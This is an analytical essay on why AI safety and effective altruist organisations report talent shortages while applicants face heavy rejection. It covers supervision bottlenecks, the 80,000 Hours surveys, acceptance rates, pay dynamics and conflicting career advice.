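Raemon guessed that management was the largest bottleneck, followed closely by mentorship, and saw no quick way to get more of either. The best mentors were already mentoring, and doing more of it would take time from their other valuable work. People with more free time usually knew less and were more likely to steer a newcomer wrong. An organisation could train its junior staff to become mentors, but that would take years.

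G. Gordon Worley III disagreed about the supply of mentors. He had seen many people mentor well when an organised scheme matched them with someone, then stop when the scheme ended. He concluded that plenty of good mentors were not good at starting the relationship. Raemon agreed that making it easier to start was an obvious improvement. Worley's point probably holds best for career advice, which almost any thoughtful person in the field can give. Supervising research also requires an understanding of the particular project, which a matching scheme can't provide.

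### What employers told MATS in late 2025

The fullest account of how a lack of supervision affects hiring comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to pick the interviewees' organizations, which were AI companies, non-profits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

The report gives overall impressions and does not count answers, so a reader can't tell whether nearly all of the interviewees described the same shortage or only a vocal third did. The sample did not include the juniors whom employers were turning away. MATS has an interest in the result, since the report calls fellowships crucial to hiring and appeals for donations. But the report also includes employers' complaint that three-month projects like those at MATS are often too short to judge someone, which a purely promotional document would not emphasize.

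According to the interviewees, employers are so selective because they are short of supervisors. They look for people who can already work independently, but independence is hard to judge from outside. Employers can't tell from a published paper how much of the thinking came from a supervisor, and they can tell even less from a polished interview. So they rely on recommendations from people they trust. Newcomers usually earn these by working under a senior researcher, but senior researchers have no time, so the shortage of supervisors makes it harder to get a recommendation as well as training.

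This explanation is plausible, but heavy use of references doesn't prove it. The funder in Alfrink's first anecdote relied on references because it couldn't evaluate the project, and supervision was not a factor. An employer with spare supervisors but no time to read applications might also rely on references.

According to the interviews, some larger, well-established organisations were an exception. They clearly had room for more people, but internal rules capped the size of each team, so more mentors or better selection would not let them take on more staff.

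AI tools have changed what juniors can offer. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that how they worked had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that could build whole software features alone. Routine work used to be part of what juniors offered in return for supervision. If an agent can do that work, a busy researcher has less reason to take on someone who also needs teaching.

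Ryan Kidd of MATS was more hopeful about young applicants in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said AI tools are so new that young people who use them constantly can be better with them than older professionals. AI might also take over some of the teaching, by explaining papers or checking a beginner's code. But neither skill with AI tools nor this kind of teaching gives a newcomer the research judgement that employers told MATS they most wanted.

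### How fast can experienced people train others?

Money alone may not make the field grow faster, because experienced people can supervise only so many newcomers at a time. Suppose each can supervise two, every newcomer eventually becomes a supervisor, nobody leaves, and nobody experienced arrives from outside. At least a third of the field must then be experienced at any moment, so the field can at most triple in the time it takes to train someone.

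If training takes one year, the field can triple every year. If it takes two years, the field can grow by at most about 73% a year (√3 ≈ 1.73), and if it takes three, by at most 44%. A donor can raise these limits by funding something that shortens training or brings in experienced people, but not by funding more junior posts.

Some teams have grown faster than that. On the podcast, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that the non-profit FAR.AI was doubling. A single team can do this by recruiting people trained elsewhere and by giving each manager more people. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI might have 10 to 20, and he believed that one person on the Anthropic team had 18. Even if that person spent a 40-hour week only on managing, each report would get just over two hours. Kidd said that when a team grows this quickly, the main question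 about an applicant becomes whether they are good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon manage others.

Fellowships need supervisors too. MATS's job advertisement *Program Talent Manager* describes plans for three or more cohorts a year, each with more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors. If every programme had about two fellows per mentor, as in MATS's plans, the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows Zurek expects in 2026 would need 1,000 to 1,250 mentor placements. Many mentors presumably take part more than once, and guiding two fellows for three months is much less work than managing two employees for years. Still, a new fellowship may leave some senior researchers with less time for the juniors in their own organisations.

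### Which remedies relieve which limit?

Of the proposals in the MATS report, the easiest to carry out is a structured evaluation that a mentor completes when a fellow leaves, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make vetting easier because the mentor already knows the answers and several employers could use the same form. But a generous mentor and a strict one would mean different things by "excellent", so employers would need to see how each mentor had rated earlier fellows. Evaluations would also help only people who had already won a place on a fellowship.

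Some employers wanted four-week work trials solely to assess people. They thought these could screen four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research. In a hypothetical comparison, one candidate in five is suitable. A twelve-week programme judges everyone correctly, while a four-week trial approves two-thirds of the suitable candidates and one-sixth of the unsuitable ones.

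| | Twelve-week programme | Four-week trials |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 10 | 45 |
| Suitable people among them | 2 | 9 |
| Suitable people approved | 2 | 6 |
| Unsuitable people approved | 0 | 6 |

The short trials find three times as many good people, but half of those they approve are unsuitable. An organisation with spare supervisors might accept that, but one that can supervise only two newcomers would be better off with the longer programme. In 2018, Open Philanthropy's staff usually needed about two months to tell whether someone suited the job, so four weeks may be too short to assess research judgement, though it may be enough for a well-defined engineering task.

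Other interviewees wanted to observe newcomers for longer. This makes the assessment more accurate and gives the newcomer more time to learn, but it also occupies a supervisor for longer, which leaves fewer places. Some programmes have chosen an intermediate length. yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) announced an eight-week fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fellows would choose a project in the first week and work on it for the other seven, and one of the main aims was to find full-time staff.

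None of these proposals creates more supervisors, though splitting the job between two people might come closer. Kidd described a model at Google in which one person guides the research and another manages the people, and MATS tries to do the same with its mentors and research managers. A mentor who doesn't have to handle planning, motivation and career worries can give technical advice to more newcomers. MATS also recommends placing governance fellows in congressional offices and agencies, which can add training capacity because the supervisors there work outside AI safety.

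A commenter on Raemon's 2021 post suggested that organisations let willing staff spend an hour or two a week mentoring each newcomer for a month. That is four to eight hours per newcomer, which could help many people plan their careers but is far too little to teach someone to run a research project.

### Why employers see a shortage and applicants see a surplus

Suppose 300 people apply for one research job. Three could work independently from the first day, and another 60 could do so after six months of close supervision. The employer has 63 suitable candidates if a senior researcher has time to teach. If nobody does, the hiring manager will sincerely report that good people are hard to find, because only three candidates are suitable and other employers may want them too.

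Each applicant sees 299 rivals, many of them obviously capable. The 60 who needed only some supervision can reasonably believe that the field has more talent than it can use. They cannot tell from a standard rejection that the employer would have wanted them if it had one more supervisor.

Kidd said on the podcast that hiring managers had told MATS they had money and a clear need, but that people were "not at our bar". He thought many people who did a moderate amount of retraining still weren't hired partly because employers needed recruits who could quickly lead research or manage others. In the example, if fellowships produced another 60 people of the same kind, the employer would have 360 applicants and the same three it could use. More training of that sort would make the surplus look larger to applicants without easing the employer's shortage, unless it helped some of them reach the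 point where they could work alone.

A vetting shortage can produce the same pair of complaints. To tell the two apart, one could ask an employer whether it would hire its best rejected applicant if someone else supervised that person for free for the first six months. An employer that says yes lacks training capacity. One that says no is probably looking for a skill or kind of experience that six months can't supply, and one that doesn't know which rejected applicant was best lacks vetting capacity.

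## What do surveys, rejection rates and pay show?

People arguing about whether a field is talent-constrained usually cite surveys of employers, rejection rates or pay. Surveys show that employers value the staff they have, and rejection rates show that many people want the jobs, but both are consistent with almost any explanation of why posts stay empty. Pay could be more informative, because only some kinds of shortage give employers a reason to raise it. Most published figures cover effective altruist organisations in general, with AI safety as a small part.

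### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

The best-known figures come from two surveys of the leaders of effective altruist organisations, both published by 80,000 Hours. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 37. Most respondents answered at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California. Only about five of the 2018 respondents came from AI companies or from groups working mainly on AI safety, though a few others worked at research centres with AI programmes.

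In 2018, leaders had to think of a typical recent hire, senior or junior, and say how much money they would need that day to be indifferent about the person having to "stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The 2017 question was about the person not having been available to hire for another three years, which is closer to a late arrival than a departure.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
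| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Constrained by talent (0–4), average | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Constrained by funding (0–4), average | 1.1 | 1.5 |

80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. With about 25 answers a year, the new wording and a few different respondents could account for the increase. The spread within each year matters more than the change between them. Nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire in 2018 said $10 million or more, while others said a few hundred thousand dollars.

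In answer to a separate question in 2017, the median leader thought that doubling their organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let it do 40% more. A quality-adjusted pool could double through twice as many applicants of the same quality or the same number of better ones, so the answer can't distinguish a shortage of applicants from a skill mismatch.

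One 2018 survey question specifically about AI safety asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Because the question assumed someone good enough to be hired, the answers show how much leaders valued such people but not how rare they were.

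80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely much on any of these numbers, because many respondents had answered quickly and from instinct. In 2017, many answered one of the harder questions with 1/x instead of x, and the 2017 results may have influenced some of the 2018 respondents.

### A proven employee and a new search

The same organisations were hiring slowly, which puzzled readers. The apparent conflict arose largely because the survey asked about people who had already been through a search, a trial and months of training.

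Suppose half of an employer's recruits turn out to be worth $600,000 over three years and the other half are worth nothing. Each search uses senior staff time worth $150,000. An employer about to lose a proven recruit would want $600,000 in compensation, but should expect a new search to gain only $150,000 (half of $600,000, minus the cost of the search). If its senior staff have something better to do, the employer can sensibly value its last recruit very highly and still not look for another.

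The person who wrote the survey question explained it in the comments on 80,000 Hours' October 2018 forum post. They had asked about past hires because leaders could judge an employee they knew more reliably than they could remember their expectations before hiring. Leaders asked to recall those expectations might have reported their current opinion instead, which would only have looked like a forecast. Forecasting the next hire seemed difficult too, since nobody knew how well the next search would go. This is a reasonable defence of the question as a measure of how employers felt about their staff. But readers were using the answers to decide whether to apply for jobs, and the commenter conceded that the choice was probably a mistake.

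A commenter argued that the figures were too high even for someone who already had a job offer, because most of the work of training a recruit and learning to trust them still lay ahead. If a recruit produces $1 million but takes up senior staff time that could otherwise produce $950,000, the organisation gains only $50,000. Someone who could donate more than that should probably earn to give. 80,000 Hours agreed that applicants should use a lower figure, but thought that leaders had already allowed for the work of managing people. It estimated that subtracting a month of senior staff time for the search would reduce the value of a junior hire by about 14%.

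80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) later offered four explanations for the high values. The leaders might be wrong, which 80,000 Hours considered quite likely. Their recruits might be much better than the next-best candidates. The organisations might raise money so easily that extra donations were of little use to them. Or they might be trying to avoid another search. 80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, but noted that if this last reason were a major one, vetting would be a key bottleneck.

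It also showed how the cost of management can make small differences between candidates look large. In its example, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After that cost, the employer would gain $50,000 from the first, $10,000 from the second and nothing from the third. The employer will value the first highly and reject the third, who is two-thirds as productive. A survey of this employer would seem to show that good people are rare, but if management cost half as much, all three would be worth hiring, with a gain of at least $50,000 from each.

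80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers either to create a job applicant for an employer or to give money to any organisations the employer names. The applicant would be as far ahead of the next-best candidate as the employer's last recruit seemed before being hired. This wording removes the benefit of hindsight, and because the money can go elsewhere, an organisation with plenty of money can no longer treat a donation as worthless.

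The later *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which covered the effective altruism community, separated two of the quantities that the old question had combined. On average, organisations valued hiring their first choice over their second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They valued filling the post at all, rather than leaving it empty, at $272,222 and $1,450,000 respectively. If the averages are comparable, the second choice would have provided about two-thirds of the value of the first in both cases, which suggests that a typical search found more than one person worth hiring. The averages don't describe the searches that employers complain about, in which they found nobody to hire.

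### What a rejection rate can and can't show

In 2020, the forum post *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* tried to check the surveys against what happened when organisations hired. It cited a third survey, from 2019, in which organisations rated themselves 3 out of 5 for talent constraints and 1 out of 5 for funding constraints. The survey defined a talent score of 1 as being able to hire many outstanding candidates if the organisation chose to, or if it had the money or capacity to absorb them. It defined a 5 as being unable to get any of the people needed, or losing good staff. An employer with many good applicants but no supervisors should therefore have answered 1, so the score of 3 is better evidence of a lack of suitable people than the earlier surveys' scores are.

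Besides Open Philanthropy's 2018 search, the post described a hiring round at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had 66 applicants in two weeks for two jobs, gave four of them trials and hired two. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, received 140 applications in 2019 and about 2,000 in 2020, for 15 to 20 places. The post concluded that several organisations were not talent-constrained, despite what the surveys suggested.

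A reviewer objected that the post was testing one claim with two kinds of evidence. Surveys can show that organisations say they are talent-constrained, and hiring records can show that they reject most applicants. Both can be true, so high rejection rates can't refute the claim about what organisations say. The reviewer recommended making claims narrow enough to check, such as that employers reject most candidates for operations manager who have two years of similar experience. The author agreed, later added a note that the post had "horribly failed" to be concrete, and wrote a new version, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*.

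The new version compared the organisations' acceptance rates with those of Harvard and the start-up programme Y Combinator, and found them similar. But the author was no longer sure that this showed anything about the number of good candidates. Charity Entrepreneurship's figures justify the doubt, because its acceptance rate was low both when it was short of suitable people and when it expected to have plenty. In 2019, it accepted about 12% of applicants, filled 17 of roughly 20 places and would have taken more people if the applicants had been better. In 2020, it expected to accept fewer than 1% and to find more good people than it could fund.

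A commenter made the same point in the 2018 discussion of Todd's list of misconceptions on the 80,000 Hours site. Todd had suggested that employers publish their ratios of applicants to hires, and the commenter replied that a Walmart in Washington, DC had an acceptance rate of about 2.6%. Business Insider's *Applicants For Jobs At The New DC Walmart Face Worse Odds* reported that the shop had more than 23,000 applications for 600 jobs, while Harvard accepted 6.1% of its applicants. The shop's low rate did not mean that good shop assistants were rarer than good students. The commenter added that the average applicant's quality is just as uninformative. If the ten best candidates each have 15 years' experience, it doesn't matter that the typical one has less than a year.

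An acceptance rate is the number of people hired divided by the number who applied, so it doesn't measure how many people are suitable. In the earlier example of an organisation with ten posts, the employer short of applicants hires 2 of 20, or 10%. The other four employers hire 2 of 400, or 0.5%, whether they lack a rare skill, senior candidates, time to assess people or supervisors. A very low rate is therefore fairly good evidence against a simple applicant shortage, but it can't distinguish between the other explanations. People still try to use it to do so. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* joked in 2025 that an honest employer would tell doubtful candidates not to bother, because "our inbox will be full by lunch".

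Counting finalists is a better method because finalists have usually passed some tests. The 2020 rewrite found that research posts typically had about twice as many finalists as hires. Charity Entrepreneurship had only 27 finalists for about 20 places in 2019, which fits its complaint about quality. However, an employer with little time for trials will invite few finalists even if dozens of people are suitable.

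### How a shortage can last while pay rises

The reviewer of the 2020 post also objected that a shortage exists only at a given price. Onions, for example, may be unavailable at 10 rupees a kilo but available at a higher price. The reviewer asked whether organisations that were desperate for a kind of researcher had raised the salary a lot.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, when American employers complained of a lack of engineers and scientists. In the textbook account, employers who can't find enough people raise pay, which attracts workers and discourages some hiring until the shortage disappears. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained why a shortage might last. According to Freeman and Salzman's summary, Arrow and Capron attributed such shortages to rapid shifts in demand, like the one caused by America's attempt to overtake the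 Soviet Union in space technology.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for several connected types of worker. He defined a labour shortage as vacancies that employers want to fill at the wage they currently pay but can't. For a single type of worker, his model reduces to two equations. Let X be the number of vacancies and p the level of pay:

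dp/dt = kX

dX/dt = e − skX

Here k is how much employers raise pay each year per vacancy, e is the number of vacancies that growing demand adds each year, and s is the number that each unit of extra pay removes. The number of vacancies, X, rises until pay increases remove them as fast as demand adds them, at X = e/(sk). From then on, pay rises by e/s every year and the shortage stays the same size.

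Suppose, with invented numbers, that demand adds 60 vacancies a year, each extra $1,000 of pay removes five, and employers raise pay by $100 a year for every vacancy. The shortage levels off at 120 vacancies, with pay rising by $12,000 a year. If employers instead raise pay by $200 a year for every vacancy, the shortage levels off at 60. Pay still rises by $12,000 a year in the long run, but it stays closer to the level that would fill every post.

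AI safety in the 2010s resembles this model in one respect, because new donors raised demand for certain staff faster than the supply of suitable people could grow. If the model is right, pay for those jobs should have kept rising while they were hard to fill. The model doesn't explain jobs that stay empty for years at the same salary. Either something prevents employers from paying more, or paying more wouldn't help them.

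Pay can also help distinguish the meanings of "talent-constrained". An employer that lacks applicants, a rare skill or senior staff has a reason to offer higher salaries for the posts it struggles to fill. An employer that has 40 suitable applicants but can assess only 20 has no reason to raise the salary, since enough good people already want the job. If the limit is supervision, employers should compete for supervisors, so research managers' pay should rise faster than new researchers' pay. But pay could also rise for other reasons, such as AI companies recruiting from the same pool.

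### Why organisations did not simply pay more

In the 2017 survey, organisations that had trouble hiring could explain what they would do with more money and whether they would raise salaries. Their anonymous answers, printed at the end of the 80,000 Hours report, are more revealing than the dollar figures because they describe different hiring problems. One leader thought many good candidates didn't know about the jobs, which suggests an applicant shortage. Another said that qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought enough people could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was coming to trust and train them.

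Several organisations gave reasons more to do with pay itself. Some had institutional limits on salaries. Others feared that existing staff would resent better-paid newcomers, or that high salaries would look bad to donors. One leader guessed that a 50% pay rise would win over only one more candidate in ten but increase total costs by about 30%, because everyone would need a rise.

To show why this matters, Todd gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises all salaries by 10% to attract one more person. That person effectively costs about twice the old salary. If the staff each earned $100,000, the payroll would go from $1 million to $1.21 million (11 × $110,000), so the eleventh employee would cost $210,000. The effect grows with the size of the team, and with 30 staff the same rise would make the next employee cost $410,000.

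Ordinary companies behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"*, an article from Northwestern University's business school, describes research into why firms often don't raise wages to fill vacancies. Two factors were that current employees would ask for rises too and that wages are hard to lower later. In the data, firms that paid more searched for longer, so a vacancy alone is not a sign of low pay.

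Todd's calculation shows that a pay rise is expensive, but not that it is a bad investment. In his example, the extra cost beyond an ordinary salary is $110,000 a year, or $330,000 over three years. The median leader in 2018 valued a junior hire at $450,000 over the same period and a senior one at $3 million. If those values were net of salary and a 10% rise would have brought in one more such person, most organisations with ten staff should have paid it. Their reluctance suggests that the survey values were too high, that the organisations doubted higher pay would attract anyone suitable, or that they were underpaying.

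Behar favoured the last of these in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, the 2019 post that proposed a definition based on competitive pay. He thought many people in the community confused a willingness to work for little with being right for a job. One respondent to the 2017 survey had indeed claimed that the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. If so, low pay may help to select for commitment. But it also excludes committed people with children or debts, and an employer won't find out how many there are unless it offers more.

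### Data that would separate the explanations

Employers' hiring records already include much of the evidence needed to settle this. The table shows what those records should contain under each explanation, if it were the only limit. The last column assumes that a donor funds more junior places but not more recruiters or supervisors.

| Explanation | Suitable applicants per post | Usual reason for rejection | Supervisors' load | Extra junior places |
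|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant shortage | Few, from a small pool | No single reason | Light | Stay empty |
| Skill mismatch | Few, from a large pool | Lacks a particular skill | Light | Stay empty or go to weaker people |
| Senior shortage | Few for senior posts, many for junior ones | Lacks experience | Light | Go to good people |
| Too little vetting capacity | Many, but the employer can't identify them | Nobody assessed the person properly | Light | Stay empty |
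| Too little training capacity | Many | Would need too much help | Heavy | Go to good people who then get little help |

To count suitable applicants, an employer has to define "suitable" before reading the applications. It should also keep separate counts of applicants who could do the job immediately and those who would first need supervision. Employers could publish combined figures for several posts so that nobody could identify a candidate.

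The time a job takes to fill is useful only if the employer divides it into stages. Suppose two jobs each stay empty for eight months. If the first suitable person applies in the seventh month, the employer needs better candidates. If that person applies in the first week and waits seven months for a decision, the employer needs a faster process. The same records should include salaries. A commenter on the October 2018 post from 80,000 Hours proposed asking organisations how hard each kind of job was to fill and how their pay compared with what staff could earn in business or at other non-profits.

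The most direct test would be to add places and track how the additional people do. MATS, for example, added 22 places between summer 2025 and summer 2026. If it ranked applicants on admission, it could wait a year or two and then compare the research and employment of the 22 lowest-ranked people it accepted with those of the rest. If the 22 did about as well, the fellowship had probably been rejecting good people for lack of places. If they did much worse with the same amount of supervision, it was probably running out of suitable applicants, even though it still rejected more than nine in ten.

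## Why did job seekers get contradictory advice?

People who wanted to work on AI safety heard that the field was short of talent, and then got at least five different pieces of advice: apply now, retrain first, gain seniority elsewhere, start an organisation, or earn to give. Each is good advice under some meanings of "talent-constrained" and poor advice under others, and advisers often didn't say which meaning they had in mind. The best-documented case, from 2019, mostly concerns jobs in other parts of effective altruism, but job seekers were still asking the same question in 2026.

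### When each instruction is sound

| Advice | Sound when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Apply now | Too few people apply, or the reader already has the rare skill | Many suitable people are already applying |
| Retrain first | Employers lack a skill that the reader can learn in time | Employers have trained applicants but nobody to supervise them |
| Gain seniority elsewhere | Senior posts are empty and experience from other fields carries over | Employers want years in AI safety itself |
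| Start an organisation | Existing employers can't take on all the suitable people | The founder can't manage newcomers either, or funders have no time to assess the plan |
| Earn to give | The reader earns well and fits none of the scarce roles | The chosen organisation already has money it can't spend |

Telling job seekers only that the field needs talent doesn't help them choose what to do, because the best choice depends on what employers lack. If employers lack applicants, a capable graduate with a new machine-learning degree and no research experience should apply now, since another year of study would be a waste. If they lack a skill she could learn in a year, she should learn it first. If they lack supervisors, they will probably reject her now, and again after another year of study unless it teaches her to work alone, so a job with a good manager outside the field may be her best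 preparation.

Gaining seniority outside AI safety is risky because "senior" has several meanings. Thirteen of the experienced professionals interviewed in *New talent is coming to AI safety* called entering the field their most complicated career change.

Earning to give belongs on the list because someone who fits none of the scarce roles can donate to a different organisation, perhaps one that is turning good applicants away. Extra money filled no posts in any of the five cases in the earlier example because they involved a single employer that already had the money.

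### Twenty positions and no offer

In February 2019, someone published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the Effective Altruism Forum under a pseudonym. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months, they had applied for 20 positions and received no offers.

The positions involved working on the long-term future, building the effective altruism movement, and supporting these efforts through work such as grantmaking. They included chief of staff to William MacAskill and research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Only a few directly concerned AI, such as project manager for an AI governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute.

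The hours the applicant listed for each application add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant guessed that finding vacancies, choosing between them and researching visas would roughly double that. The longest application, for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours, including 30 spent writing a research proposal. The applicant was paid for some of the time spent on four of the 20 applications.

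The total of 20 includes three processes the applicant dropped out of, one in which the organisation decided not to hire anyone, and a speculative application that got no reply. The applicant reached the last stage about five times, and was usually told that they would have passed the hiring bar but someone else was better. Employers may say this to be kind, but if it was true, each of them had at least two suitable candidates, so a shortage of applicants or skills can't explain those rejections.

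### What the applicant thought the phrase promised

In the comments, the applicant said they had thought the organisations were "really talent-starved and needed me", and that a job would be easy to get. They called this their own fault, but they had been to several conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, and still found it easy to get that impression. Todd's warning for 80,000 Hours that a skill gap does not make jobs easy to get appeared only in November 2018, when most of the applicant's year was over.

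The expectation changed how the applicant spent their time. Their other leading options were to work in biosecurity, at almost any organisation, or to take a master's degree in machine learning. Biosecurity was a large, unfamiliar field where they would have had to find and judge employers alone, whereas they received vacancies at effective altruist organisations by email. Someone who expects an offer soon has little reason to begin the harder search. The applicant wrote that if they had known the odds, they might have applied for a few jobs at effective altruist organisations and looked into biosecurity in the meantime.

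Todd estimated that 1–10% of applicants succeed in a typical hiring process. If the applicant had a 10% chance at each of the 17 positions they pursued to the end, and the results were independent, their chance of getting no offer would have been 17%. With a 3% chance at each, it would have been 60%. A year of rejections was therefore quite likely even for a candidate somewhat better than average.

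Personal advice also conflicted. The applicant asked ten well-informed people to rank the same list of options. Six put the Open Philanthropy job first, but among the remaining options the ten divided almost evenly between management at an effective altruist organisation, biosecurity, and the machine-learning degree. Another commenter had similarly noticed that advisers nearly all agreed that a job at a well-known organisation would be excellent but disagreed about every alternative, which made the most competitive jobs look like the safest recommendation.

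Invitations to apply made things worse, because the applicant had received several that seemed heavily personalised and took them as a sign of being halfway to a job. Muehlhauser, who had run Open Philanthropy's search, replied that almost all of its invitations were only lightly personalised.

Many employers had not understood the market either. By the applicant's estimate, about half of the organisations said they were surprised by how strong the applicants were. Muehlhauser thought these jobs had become much harder to get over the previous couple of years, and that many people, including him to some extent, had only realised this very recently. The advice to apply may have been sound at first, and people may have kept repeating it after conditions changed.

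### What did the confusion cost?

Others added their own figures below the post. One person had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018, plus a week and between $1,000 and $5,000 on a trip from Germany to a conference in San Francisco. The trip cost between 10% and 50% of their available savings. Another had spent about 70 hours, not counting a paid trial of a week and a half. Both found positions. A recent graduate who had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months wrote that this had worsened their depression and anxiety.

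These burdens are mostly part of a competitive job search, and successful applicants faced them too. One commenter pointed out that people with science doctorates often spend months on dozens of applications outside effective altruism. The design of the tests also added some of the hours. For one written exercise, Open Philanthropy told candidates that people had taken two to eight hours in the past, but set no limit. The applicant spent 16 hours on it, and three acquaintances spent 8, 16 and 24. Muehlhauser called the missing limit an oversight and added one to the draft instructions.

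The applicant believed that with accurate information they would probably have chosen positions more carefully and explored other careers sooner, but allowed that they might have sent the same applications with lower hopes. In that case, the misunderstanding wasted little of their time but caused a good deal of distress. They described the message they felt they had received as "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", but stressed that nobody had literally said it.

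### The response of April 2019

Two months later, a writer doing contract work for 80,000 Hours, who was due to join its staff that September, published a personal response on the forum. It argued that readers were drawing conclusions the research could not support, and that 80,000 Hours had inadvertently encouraged some of those conclusions.

One reason was that 80,000 Hours, a small team, had started by looking for jobs at the organisations it knew best. It would rarely miss a vacancy at an effective altruist organisation but could easily miss a better one in a government department, so readers who treated its job board as a ranking would overrate the familiar employers. The writer thought that most people's best options lay elsewhere, and that it could be worth spending substantial time building the skills for a particular role.

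The mixed audience caused another problem. For years, 80,000 Hours had repeated that effective altruism was about more than earning to give, because many outsiders still thought otherwise. Regular readers heard this so often that some concluded earning to give was a bad choice for nearly everyone, though the writer said 80,000 Hours considered it the best option for a substantial number of people. The organisation had also begun to write more for people in mid-career, and students read those pages as if they described jobs already open to them.

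The response also objected to ranking every career by impact on a single list. Each person has a different list because different options are open to them, and the order depends partly on what other people will do. If two equally good candidates want the same post, for example, the second adds little by competing for it and may do more good in a less prestigious job that would otherwise stay empty.

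This is a better way to read career advice, but as the writer acknowledged, it leaves the hardest step to the reader. People used 80,000 Hours because they could not work out their own lists. The applicant made the more practical suggestion of publishing guides to fields such as biosecurity and sending emails about vacancies in those fields.

### The case for telling people to apply

The original message has a reasonable defence. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to the applicant's post, repeating Todd's point about specific skills and saying that the organisation now focused its coaching on people who had shown they could excel in the careers that needed them. An urgent appeal may be right for someone who already has a rare skill and doesn't know that anyone wants it.

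Discouraging people from applying also has downsides. Muehlhauser had heard of people who decided not to apply because they didn't want to waste an employer's time. He asked them to apply anyway, since Open Philanthropy could reject a larger share at each stage if it was short of staff to review applications. Some of its recent recruits had probably applied because they were encouraged to.

In the 2025 discussion under *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, an 80,000 Hours staff member gave similar reasons for not telling doubtful candidates not to apply. She thought women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personalities were more likely to rule themselves out. She also cared most about qualities such as judgement and organisation, which are harder to describe in an advertisement than specific skills, so a stern warning might deter the people she wanted. Ball, who wrote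 the post and is herself a woman from an ethnic minority, replied that applicants may be the best judges of their own fit.

The weakness of this defence is that people who fit scarce roles often can't tell that they do. Muehlhauser admitted that it was unclear, especially to applicants, what Open Philanthropy was looking for. When a message meant for a few specialists reaches everyone, each reader has to guess whether it applies to them.

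Muehlhauser also noted that whether an application is worth the applicant's time is a separate question. An employer gains from each additional good candidate, but the candidates put in most of the time. One hiring manager in the same discussion estimated that a single search had taken more than a thousand hours of other people's time. The applicant proposed that employers publish how many people applied last time, how many received personal invitations, and how long the process would take. These figures would help people judge their chances without telling anyone not to apply, although they would still put off some underconfident people.

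### The same question in 2026

In February 2026, Nicolae, a forum user who posts as Nick, asked why 80,000 Hours said that urgent problems needed more people when each vacancy seemed to attract hundreds of strong candidates. If the real plan was for a few people to get jobs while the rest donated, volunteered or did unpaid research, Nicolae thought advisers should say so plainly.

Barnes, the job board manager, gave two explanations: applicants with great credentials often lacked the context and particular skills that a job required, and organisations had too little management capacity. These explanations, a skill mismatch and a lack of training capacity, lead to different advice. An applicant who lacks context should acquire it, but may still be turned away if the employer lacks managers.

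Nicolae was not satisfied with either. An employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever needs the least help, so "not exactly a fit" may only mean that the employer can be picky. Technology companies had hired quickly during the pandemic and trained people who were not perfect matches, which to Nicolae was how employers behave when a need is urgent. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter discussing Google's hiring pointed out that a company with nearly 50,000 staff can take more risks on each recruit than a small non-profit can, which suggests that the comparison is imperfect.

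Nicolae asked why, if management was the limit, more of the available money was not going into middle managers, induction and training. Part of the answer, judging by another participant's comments, is that the movement had little experience of managing people and little knowledge of how to expand an organisation well. Money can pay for courses and salaries, but good managers take longer to develop. Coefficient Giving's $50 million for Kairos later in 2026 shows that funders were willing to pay for training, though much of that training brings in newcomers who will need managers themselves.

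A commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos across the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement describes the tacos accurately, but people who drove across town for them will still be annoyed and may not come back. The commenter suggested that the restaurant keep advertising but mention that it only has enough for the first 50 customers. Someone trying to change careers while caring for small children agreed, and wanted to know whether organisations could fill all their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges before spending scarce time on applications.

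The complaint is common well beyond AI safety. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) reported a LinkedIn survey in which two-thirds of recruiters said it had become harder to find qualified people, although the number of applicants for open roles had doubled since spring 2022. Figures from animal advocacy suggest how both sides can be right. In the 2025 thread, someone who works on recruitment in that field reported that employers had readvertised 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of other jobs. Employers may readvertise for several reasons, but a sevenfold difference suggests that some jobs were harder to fill even while good candidates went without work.

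### What advisers recommended in 2026

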